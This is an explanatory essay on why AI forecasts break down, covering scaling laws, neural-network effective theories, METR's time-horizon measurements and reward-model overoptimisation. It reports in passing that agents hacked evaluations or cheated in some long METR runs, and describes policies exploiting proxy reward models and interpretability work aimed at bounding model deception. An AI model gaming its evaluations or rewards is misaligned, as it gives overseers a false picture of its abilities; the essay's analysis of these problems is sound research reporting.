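One reason is that many tasks require a series of correct steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 95% accuracy per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time.

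Now suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power halves the rate of mistakes, which is a perfectly steady power law.

| Computing power | Mistakes per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |

A researcher who tried the two smallest models 50 times each would probably see no successes, and might conclude that such models cannot do the task. Measuring the accuracy of each step would reveal the trend. Even then, a small error in the forecast accuracy per step causes a much larger error in the predicted success rate. If the true accuracy per step is 94% or 96% instead of the predicted 95%, the success rate is 29% or 44% instead of 36%.

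Changing how researchers score a task does not always make improvement look gradual. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which a different scoring method smoothed out sudden improvements, and other work in which some tasks still improved abruptly. In real tasks, unlike in the example, models can also sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes.

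### How often test scores follow a law

"Downstream" tasks are tests of ability, such as answering questions, as opposed to predicting text. Several studies had reported that scores on them follow a simple formula, for example

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

To find out how common this was, Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed the results of a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which covered 46 tasks, many of them widely used. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). The other 28 fell into five groups: those where performance got worse as models grew, got better and then worse, showed no trend, showed a very noisy trend, or jumped suddenly.

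The apparent law also depended on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, the two kinds of model followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models seemed better when the loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models seemed better when it was measured on code.

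This is probably because C4 contains little code. A model trained on it has a high loss on code even if it is good at everyday reasoning, so its test scores look surprisingly high for that loss. The two comparisons use the same models and test scores and differ only in the horizontal axis.

Finally, they compared Gadre's results with 200 saved models from a 2025 study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. These models had 20 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on five collections of text. The two studies shared ten tasks, and three of these scaled differently.

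- CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean law in Magnusson's. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer choices.
- MMLU scores, which cover school and university subjects, improved in both studies, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed greatly.
- BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results and none in Magnusson's. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of losses among Magnusson's models.

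The BoolQ result shows that "no trend" can mean too little data rather than no law, so the 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and models, not a fixed property of AI systems. But to a forecaster, having too little data looks the same as having no law. Lourie and colleagues advise checking that a law holds for the specific task and set-up before relying on it.

### Can better methods restore predictability?

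They also accept that the problem may be temporary. Training neural networks was once notoriously difficult but became routine as methods improved, and they suggest that forecasting could become routine too.

Some evidence supports this. The unified formula of Caballero and colleagues predicted the average error rate on eight common-sense tests to within about 1.3% for one family of models, while the standard formula was off by 4.5%. But averaging hides irregularities in individual tests, so predicting the average is easier than predicting 46 tasks separately.

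*Small-Scale Experiments* describes a way to avoid the problem for some decisions. It cites evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. A researcher choosing between two designs can then compare their losses without predicting test scores. The method does not work for comparing training data, for the same reason that the choice of C4 or code changed the results above.

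*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which Lourie, Hu and Cho wrote with two others, offers a more direct reply. It introduces NeuNeu, a neural network that learns how test scores develop instead of assuming a formula. The team trained it on 144 training runs of open models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. NeuNeu uses the scores from the first 20% of a new run, and the probabilities that the model assigned to 256,000 individual words, to predict the scores for the rest of the run.

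| | NeuNeu | Logistic formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the score | 2.0 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |
| Picked the better of two runs | 76.6% of the time | 63.7% of the time |

The logistic formula, an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score, had an advantage in this comparison. Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

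NeuNeu remained the most accurate method on models unlike those it had learned from, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different internal design. The logistic formula's errors were about four times larger on these models than on familiar ones. NeuNeu also did well on 13 tasks left out of its training. About 90% of its improvement over the logistic formula came from using the earlier scores, and 10% from the word probabilities.

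NeuNeu also gives a range for each prediction. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. That is close, but as with the nuclear error bands, ranges can be too narrow in some cases even when they are accurate on average. A user would need to check them separately for new kinds of model, where a warning that a prediction may be wrong would be most useful.

Some tasks were hard to predict. The average error was half a percentage point on HellaSwag but more than five points on BoolQ. That is not much better than the seven points from always guessing the average score in the training data. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers and say that tasks in which a model writes its own answer may behave differently.

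NeuNeu also has a narrower use than a scaling law. It needs scores from the first fifth of a run, so a company could use it to decide whether to continue training a large model, but not to predict the model's scores before training begins.

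## Effective theories of neural networks: looking for a number that signals breakdown

A fitted scaling law contains no quantity that grows as the law nears the point where it breaks down. A theory derived from how networks work might contain one, as the pendulum's series does. Physicists who moved into AI research have found two candidates in simplified networks: the ratio of a network's depth to its width, and the number of features underlying its data.

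### Depth divided by width

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before it and passes on a result. The depth L is the number of layers, and the width n is the number of neurons in each. The weights start out random, so two networks of the same design initially compute different functions.

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on work with Boris Hanin, calculate the probability distribution of the functions that a network might compute, before and after training. They write it as a series:

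p = p₀ + p₁/n + p₂/n² + …

The first term describes an infinitely wide network. Each neuron then receives infinitely many signals, their random differences average out, and the distribution becomes a bell curve that can be calculated exactly. But this network cannot learn new internal representations of its input, because the signals in its middle layers stay as they were before training. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) calls this limit a toy model of limited use. The second term restores the interactions between neurons, which allow the network to learn representations. Roberts and Yaida calculate this term but none after it.

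The corrections also grow with depth, so the expansion parameter is r = L/n. A simple case shows why. Suppose the neurons follow the ReLU rule, which passes on positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero, and the random weights keep the average signal strength constant from layer to layer. In any one network the strength still drifts by chance. Each layer multiplies the average of its square by 1 + 5/n, so after L layers the variance of the strength, relative to its squared average, is

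(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1 ≈ 5r + (5r)²/2 + …

Roberts and Yaida's theory gives the first term, 5r, for ReLU networks. For tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, the coefficient is 2/3.

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and a width of 768. The table covers a plain ReLU network of that size and then deeper versions of it.

| Depth | r | First term | Next term | Exact variance |
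|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.016 | 7.8% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| 48 | 0.063 | 31% | 4.9% | 37% |
| 154 | 0.20 | 100% | 50% | 172% |
| 768 | 1 | 500% | 1,250% | 14,500% |

With 12 layers, the next term accounts for almost all of the error, as it did for the pendulum at small angles. When r reaches 0.2, the theory predicts that the chance variation between networks equals the squared average, and the true variation is much larger. Roberts and Yaida describe networks with r far above 1 as chaotic, with no usable effective theory. For ReLU networks, the theory becomes inaccurate well before r = 1, so 5r is a better warning than r.

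The ratio r provides an internal error estimate, which scaling laws lack, but it measures something narrow. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its r is 0.008. Judged by r, it lies further inside the theory's range than the small GPT-2, even though it has more than a thousand times as many parameters. Someone tracking r would have had no warning that GPT-3 could do things GPT-2 could not.

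Roberts and Yaida also estimate where the useful range ends. They calculate how much information one half of the final layer's neurons carries about the other half. This quantity first rises with depth and then falls, because its first term grows as r² and the next, which is negative, grows as r³. They take the peak as the boundary:

r* = 4/((20 + 3m)ν)

where m is the number of neurons in the final layer and ν is 5 for ReLU. For a width of 768, the boundary falls at about 24 layers if the final layer has two neurons and at about 12 if it has ten. GPT-2's final layer has 50,257, one for each token in its vocabulary, and the formula would then allow less than a hundredth of a layer. At the peak, the second term is always two thirds the size of the first, so the omitted terms probably matter and the boundary is rough. It also depends on which quantity one wants to predict, just as each type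 of particle collision had its own unitarity limit.

### What the theory leaves out

Most of the book concerns multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Language models are transformers, which also use attention, a mechanism that lets the model draw on other tokens in the text. The book covers transformers only in outline.

Transformers also have residual connections, which copy a signal past a layer and add it back afterwards. Roberts and Yaida calculate that, in perceptrons, multiplying the copy by γ reduces the number for ReLU from 5 to (1 − γ²)(5 − γ²), which is 0.41 when γ² is 0.9. A network could then be 12 times deeper for the same error. But designers usually set γ to 1, which violates the theory's condition for a stable signal, and control the signal in other ways. The 5 in the table is therefore wrong for the real GPT-2, and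 the theory alone doesn't give the right number. Roberts and Yaida suggest finding it by combining the theory with measurements on the network.

They write that they checked all their formulas numerically, but they chose not to print the comparisons, so readers cannot see how the error grows with r in trained networks.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) note in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* that modern theories of deep learning typically hold the training set fixed while the network grows. This is a further gap because developers of language models enlarge both.

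### A scaling law with a derived end

The model that Maloney and colleagues propose lets both grow. It has four parts:

1. Each example consists of M hidden features, which are random numbers. Some features vary much more than others: the variance of feature number I is proportional to 1/I^(1+α).
2. A "teacher" computes the correct answer for each example as a random weighted sum of all M features.
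3. A "student" sees N random mixtures of the features instead of the features themselves. It receives T examples with the teacher's answers and finds the weights that fit them best. N stands for the size of the model.
4. The loss is the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's answers on new examples.

With unlimited examples, the student can reproduce roughly the N largest features. Its loss comes from the others, and adding up their variances from N to M gives about

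(1/N^α − 1/M^α)/α

As long as N is far below M, the second term is negligible and the loss falls as 1/N^α, which is a scaling law. This power law in the loss comes from the power law in the data. If every feature after the fiftieth had been negligible, the loss would have dropped to nearly zero once N reached 50.

Too few examples limit the student in the same way as too few mixtures. Maloney and colleagues found that their simulations closely followed

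L = L₀[(1/N + 1/T)^α − 1/M^α]

for N and T below M, provided the fitting procedure included a well-chosen penalty on large weights. They had solved the model only without the penalty and arrived at this version partly by trial. In 2024 Zhengkang Zhang extended the solution to a penalty of any strength.

The formula explains why improvement levels off when only one resource grows. With α = 1 and a very large M, a student with 1,000 mixtures only halves its loss when its examples increase from 1,000 to a million, and further examples barely reduce it. Increasing N and T together avoids this plateau, which agrees with Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and the amount of text.

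The scaling law itself ends only when both N and T exceed M. The student then has enough information to recover every feature. In simulations with M = 1,000, the loss dropped abruptly to zero rather than levelling off. When the teacher's answers contained random errors, the loss instead fell as 1/T beyond that point, whatever the value of α. Language models have exponents well below 1, so such a change would make them improve faster than the old law predicts, and a developer relying on that law would underestimate the next model. Maloney and colleagues caution that the 1/T result requires the errors in different examples to be independent, which may not be true of language.

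### Can anyone measure M?

The theory derives M as the point where the scaling law stops applying, so knowing its value for real text would be valuable. Maloney and colleagues suggest fitting their formula to ever larger language models until the effect of M appears. Fits without M had worked well, and they took this as a sign that the models of 2022 had not come close to it.

One obstacle is that, below the limit, M only subtracts a constant, L₀/M^α, from the loss. Text has its own unknown constant, the irreducible loss, and a fit can determine only the difference between the two. Suppose that N counts parameters and that the size term has the constants Besiroglu and colleagues fitted. An M of about 38 billion would then lower the floor by 0.1, and an M of about 29 trillion would lower it by 0.01. The floors in the original and corrected fits to Hoffmann's runs differ by 0.12, so these fits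 could not distinguish the two cases.

Another approach is to look for the end of the power law in the data. Maloney and colleagues analysed small colour images, each described by 3,072 numbers, and Wikipedia text, with 768 numbers per token. In both datasets, the power law continued up to the number of examples or the number of input values, whichever was smaller. Passing the images through a layer of ReLU neurons extended it further. The power law ended only at the limit of what they could measure, so M could be anywhere beyond that limit.

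Ordinary estimates of a data set's dimension do not help to find M either. One common method measures how quickly the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as the data set grows. In simulations, that rate depended on α and hardly at all on M. M is much like the mass of the W boson in the 1970s, in that a theory contains it but its value cannot be determined from data well inside the range.

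### A scaling law with no end

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, also derive a scaling law from the structure of data, for a similar kind of student whose training answers contain errors. Their loss has two parts. One grows with the strength λ of the penalty on large weights, as λ^(2s), and the other shrinks, as λ^(−1/β)/n, where n is now the number of examples. Choosing the best λ makes the reducible loss fall as 1/n^α, with

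α = 2s/(2s + 1/β)

Here β measures how steeply the importance of successive features falls, and s how smooth the correct answer is. With s = 0.5, raising β from 1.5 to 3 raises the exponent from 0.6 to 0.75. (The paper's printed definition of β conflicts with its later steps, which work if the importance of feature number i falls as 1/i^β.)

This explains why scaling laws for different data can have different exponents. It also predicts that when data sources are mixed, the source whose features fall off most slowly eventually determines the exponent for the whole mixture. In a test on artificial data, making successive examples depend on each other raised the error but left the slope about the same.

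Bi and Calhoun's theory gives no limit to the scaling law because they assume that the power law in the data continues forever. Maloney and colleagues' law ends because they assume a finite M. In both theories, then, where the scaling law stops depends on what they assume about the data. Bi and Calhoun extend their result to transformers, but they again assume the power law that produces it.

### Removing fine detail from a trained network

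Safety arguments usually depend on what a particular network has learned, which neither r nor M describes. Some physicists and AI safety researchers hope to describe it using renormalisation, a systematic way of removing fine detail. A physicist averages over the smallest variations in a system, adjusts the theory's constants so that its large-scale predictions stay the same, and repeats this. Constants that shrink with each repetition are called irrelevant, and those that grow are called relevant. The nuclear theory that leaves out the rho meson is based on similar reasoning.

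For neural networks, the aim is to improve interpretability, the study of how a network's internal activity produces its output. A widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into features that people can often name. A larger autoencoder may split a "scientist" feature into separate ones for Einstein and Turing. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) compare this splitting to seeing finer detail at higher resolution, but object that current tools offer no guarantee about what they miss.

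The guarantee they want covers a measurable behaviour X, such as how often a model deceives its users, and a division of the network's features into those kept and those discarded. If the kept features stay fixed, changing the discarded ones must not shift X by more than a tolerance ε. If someone could prove this for a real model, a dangerous behaviour could not have an important cause hidden in the discarded features.

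Discarded features can have a large combined effect even if each one's effect is small. Suppose there are 10,000 and each can shift X by 0.001. The shifts will typically add up to about 0.1 if they are random and independent, but to 10 if they are all in the same direction. Despite their paper's title, Greenspan and colleagues consider a strict bound ideal but a probabilistic one more achievable. The difference matters for safety because an attacker, or training, might select the unlikely combination that a probabilistic bound allows.

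So far this is a research plan, though Greenspan and colleagues cite some partial results. Diffusion models, which generate images starting from noise, already work through an ordered series of scales, settling the overall composition before the fine texture. Some theories of very wide networks rank features by importance, and a new code library generates artificial data with a known hierarchy. None of this provides the guarantee for a language model. The paper proposes two projects for future work: a toy model showing how features combine across scales, and a general tool for extracting such features from real networks. The group expects to establish the guarantee first in toy models under restricted conditions, and acknowledges that it may weaken in realistic ones.

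### Do networks have separate scales?

Lauren Greenspan raised the most serious doubt in an earlier roadmap for the same programme, written for the research organisation PIBBSS. Physical theories often concern scales many orders of magnitude apart. For example, the beta decay of a neutron releases about 1 MeV, whereas the W boson's mass is about 80,000 MeV, so the error in Fermi's formula is around one part in ten billion. Nobody has found a comparable gap in a neural network.

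An effective theory can work without a wide gap between scales. The nuclear theory is useful even when the momentum is a third of the breakdown scale, though physicists then have to calculate several terms. Physicists know that momentum is the quantity to compare, but the equivalent for neural networks is unknown. Candidates include the length of a passage of text, the noise level in an image generator and the importance of each feature to the output. Greenspan and colleagues think the right scale may be some combination of these that researchers have yet to discover. It is also unclear what "near" should mean inside a network. In physics, most interactions act over short distances, which limits how far a small disturbance can spread.

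In Maloney and colleagues' solvable model of scaling laws, the variance of successive features follows a power law, with no gap between important and unimportant features. They found no gap in their images or text either. If variance falls as in the model with α = 1, the 60 or so largest features account for 99% of the total, but if α is 0.35, close to the exponents for language models, it takes about 300,000. The smooth improvement that makes scaling laws useful may therefore make it harder to discard detail safely.

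This doesn't rule out renormalisation. Some of its best-known successes concern materials at a critical point, such as a magnet about to lose its magnetism, where fluctuations of every size occur and power laws are common. Physicists can still simplify these systems because they can show that most microscopic details affect large-scale measurements less with each round of averaging. Deception might likewise depend on only a few of a network's features, even if predicting text requires hundreds of thousands. However, Greenspan's roadmap leaves open whether an abstract notion like deception corresponds to anything natural in a network.

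Physicists also know of "dangerously irrelevant" quantities, which shrink with each round of averaging but still decisively affect the large-scale result. Greenspan and colleagues list an equivalent feature in a network as one way their method could fail. They propose to test a scheme by disturbing only the features it discards and measuring how much the chosen behaviour changes. A large change would show that the scheme had discarded something important. Without a proof, a small change would be only ordinary test evidence, like 200 failed attempts to break out of a computer system, and limited to the disturbances tried.

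## METR's time horizon: a measurement that reports its own ceiling

Theories of neural networks cannot yet predict when a real language model will start behaving differently, so developers and regulators rely on tests. But each test can measure only a limited range of ability. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a better model can hardly score higher, and researchers call the test saturated. METR's time horizon is a well-documented example of this limit, because METR published the point above which it no longer trusted its own measurements.

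### From task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has four steps.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score as passed or failed. The first version used 170.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. If METR has no reliable times for a task, an expert estimates its length.
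3. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. Setting p to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table uses h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026.

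| Task length for a human | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The curve is shallow, so the 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% horizon. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 20 seconds, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. In a METR note on the method's limitations, one of the method's main authors estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors.

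A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, which agents usually finish much faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

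### The trend, and what a new set of tasks did to it

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. It then remeasured 14 models.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | When a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would reach a month's work |
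|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | January 2027 |

(The last column uses the new doubling times and METR's figure of 167 working hours in a month. The new trend from 2019 reuses the old measurements of the three earliest models.)

The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth since 2023 look faster even though the models had not changed. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, so it thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The choice of models affects the estimated doubling time even more than the choice of tasks, and the uncertainty interval around any one estimate does not account for which models were chosen.

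### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which an agent succeeds half the time to estimate that length. For the best models, the suite had few longer tasks. The January revision helped by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But by METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new suite was also nearly saturated.

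| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

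(The first four rows predate a correction that METR made in March 2026.)

David Rein of METR publicly warned about the interval for Opus 4.6. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," he said, as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI.

METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon measurements on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. If an agent solved three of five tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Repeated attempts add little information, because an agent that solves a task once usually solves it again. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

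Mythos has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, although it is closer to the ceiling. The narrower interval doesn't make the measurement better. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing at random from its existing tasks and attempts, and none of those tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the intervals can't show how a model would do on longer ones. The separate notice was useful because someone watching only the width of the interval might have concluded that the problem was easing.

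The 16-hour limit comes from the task set, not from AI. It resembles the cutoff in the nuclear calculations, which distorted the results at a scale set by the method. In its notice, METR doesn't specify how large the error becomes above 16 hours, so users can't choose a tolerance and calculate the corresponding limit, as they can with a pendulum.

### How much depends on the curve

Near the edge of the suite, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. In March 2026 METR published an analysis of this dependence, prompted by a mistake in its own software. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

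The logistic curve can also produce odd results when it is fitted correctly. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, on which a steep curve would predict almost certain success. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

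Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on task groups left out of the fit. The difficulty is clearer with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model solved none of those lasting two to four hours.

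The choice of tasks had an even larger effect on Opus 4.6's time horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the change came from a few machine-learning tasks that the model did especially well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human times. A review, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports that participants ran out of time after eight hours, which probably helps explain why. Because the length estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the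 best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

The published intervals were wide enough to cover most of the changes that come from choosing a different curve. METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics.

Nguyen and Fithian found a further problem well below the ceiling. They estimated how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a human needs, without assuming the shape of the relationship, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship measured so far holds for tasks longer than 30 hours, since another flat or steep stretch might begin just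 beyond the data.

### Raising the ceiling

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

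A working week is well above the old 16-hour limit, so the new tasks have extended the range. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, and expert estimates were the noisier of the two kinds of task length in the old suite.

METR and the research group Epoch AI also built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, states that agents could already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Such tasks are easier to make long because the result is easy to check by comparing the copy's behavior with the original's, but relying on this kind of check also limits them to a narrow kind of work. METR found agents much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or stealth.

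Longer tasks also give agents more chances to pass without doing the work. METR found that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Its staff review suspicious runs before publishing a horizon, but any cheating they miss would make the horizon too long.

Other researchers hit the same ceiling in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures what GPT-6 Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard ones to fit the curve well. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with lengths of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would score zero on all of them. This let them calculate a horizon, but the top of the curve depends on those assumed scores.

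*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* includes one contributor's suggestion to replace human timings with AI judgments of difficulty or data from real work. This might show how much AI speeds up research, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds, say, 200 hours.

### Other kinds of work

The kind of task can matter more than its length in determining how far it is from METR's evidence. METR's limitations note reports horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. At that ratio, a two-hour horizon in software would correspond to one to three minutes of visual computer use.

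Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a different test built from real software projects. The maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

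The November update included tasks in which success depends on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The confidence interval is wide at the 16-hour ceiling, but it does not reflect this second limit, because it is calculated from software tasks and stays the same when someone applies the result to philosophy.

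### One model's horizon and the trend

METR's chart supports the claim that a particular model has a horizon of, say, 12 hours, and the claim that horizons double every so many months and will continue to do so. The first claim fails near the suite's ceiling, where there are too few long tasks. The trend is less sensitive to errors in the horizon estimates because it depends on ratios between models. If every horizon were too high by the same factor, the doubling time would not change.

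*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by including failed human attempts and the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error confined to the longest tasks affects the trend only moderately. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours, there would be 6.7 doublings, and the doubling time would be 15% longer. Giving harder tasks to more skilled people would also distort the trend, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this.

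The main argument for extending the trend is that it has held across several orders of magnitude and that recent forecasts based on it have been too low. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24. After Opus 4.6 came out the next month, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure of about a working week supports her, although it comes from a different set of tasks. The levelling curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has so far done worse than the exponential.

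This record supports extending the trend by a few doublings for similar software tasks. It is weaker evidence of how long the recent, faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes that pace to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The November doubling time of 3.6 months does not show a slowdown yet.

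Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons do not match the work AI does inside companies. He used a general index of AI ability to estimate the horizons METR's method would give for recent models at 80% success. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

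The large ratios are mainly evidence about the kind of task. METR had already found large differences between domains, and Naam compared the companies' figures with converted scores, not with METR's measurements of the same models. His finding about growth is a stronger objection to applying the trend to real work, because a constant gap between tests and practice would not change the doubling time. But that finding rests on a short record of four months at one company.

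It is also unclear what a horizon of months or years would mean if the trend were extended that far. Most projects of that length involve other people, and METR's suite has no tasks in which an agent works with a person over several exchanges. According to METR's limitations note, there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone for three years. The forecasts are also very sensitive to whether the doublings speed up. In one model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing this assumption moves the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

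## Reward models: a training target that fails past a measurable distance

METR uses test scores to measure finished models. Developers also use scores to train models, which makes the scores less reliable because training reinforces whatever raises them, including outputs that the scorer overrates.

A reward model is a neural network that stands in for human judgement during training. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is called a proxy reward because it is a substitute for what people want.

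At first, responses with higher scores are better. But the reward model learned from one range of responses, and training gradually moves the policy outside it. For example, if human raters usually preferred the longer of two answers, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even when they are much longer than anyone wants to read. Researchers call it reward overoptimisation when the proxy score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

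### An experiment with a known right answer

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

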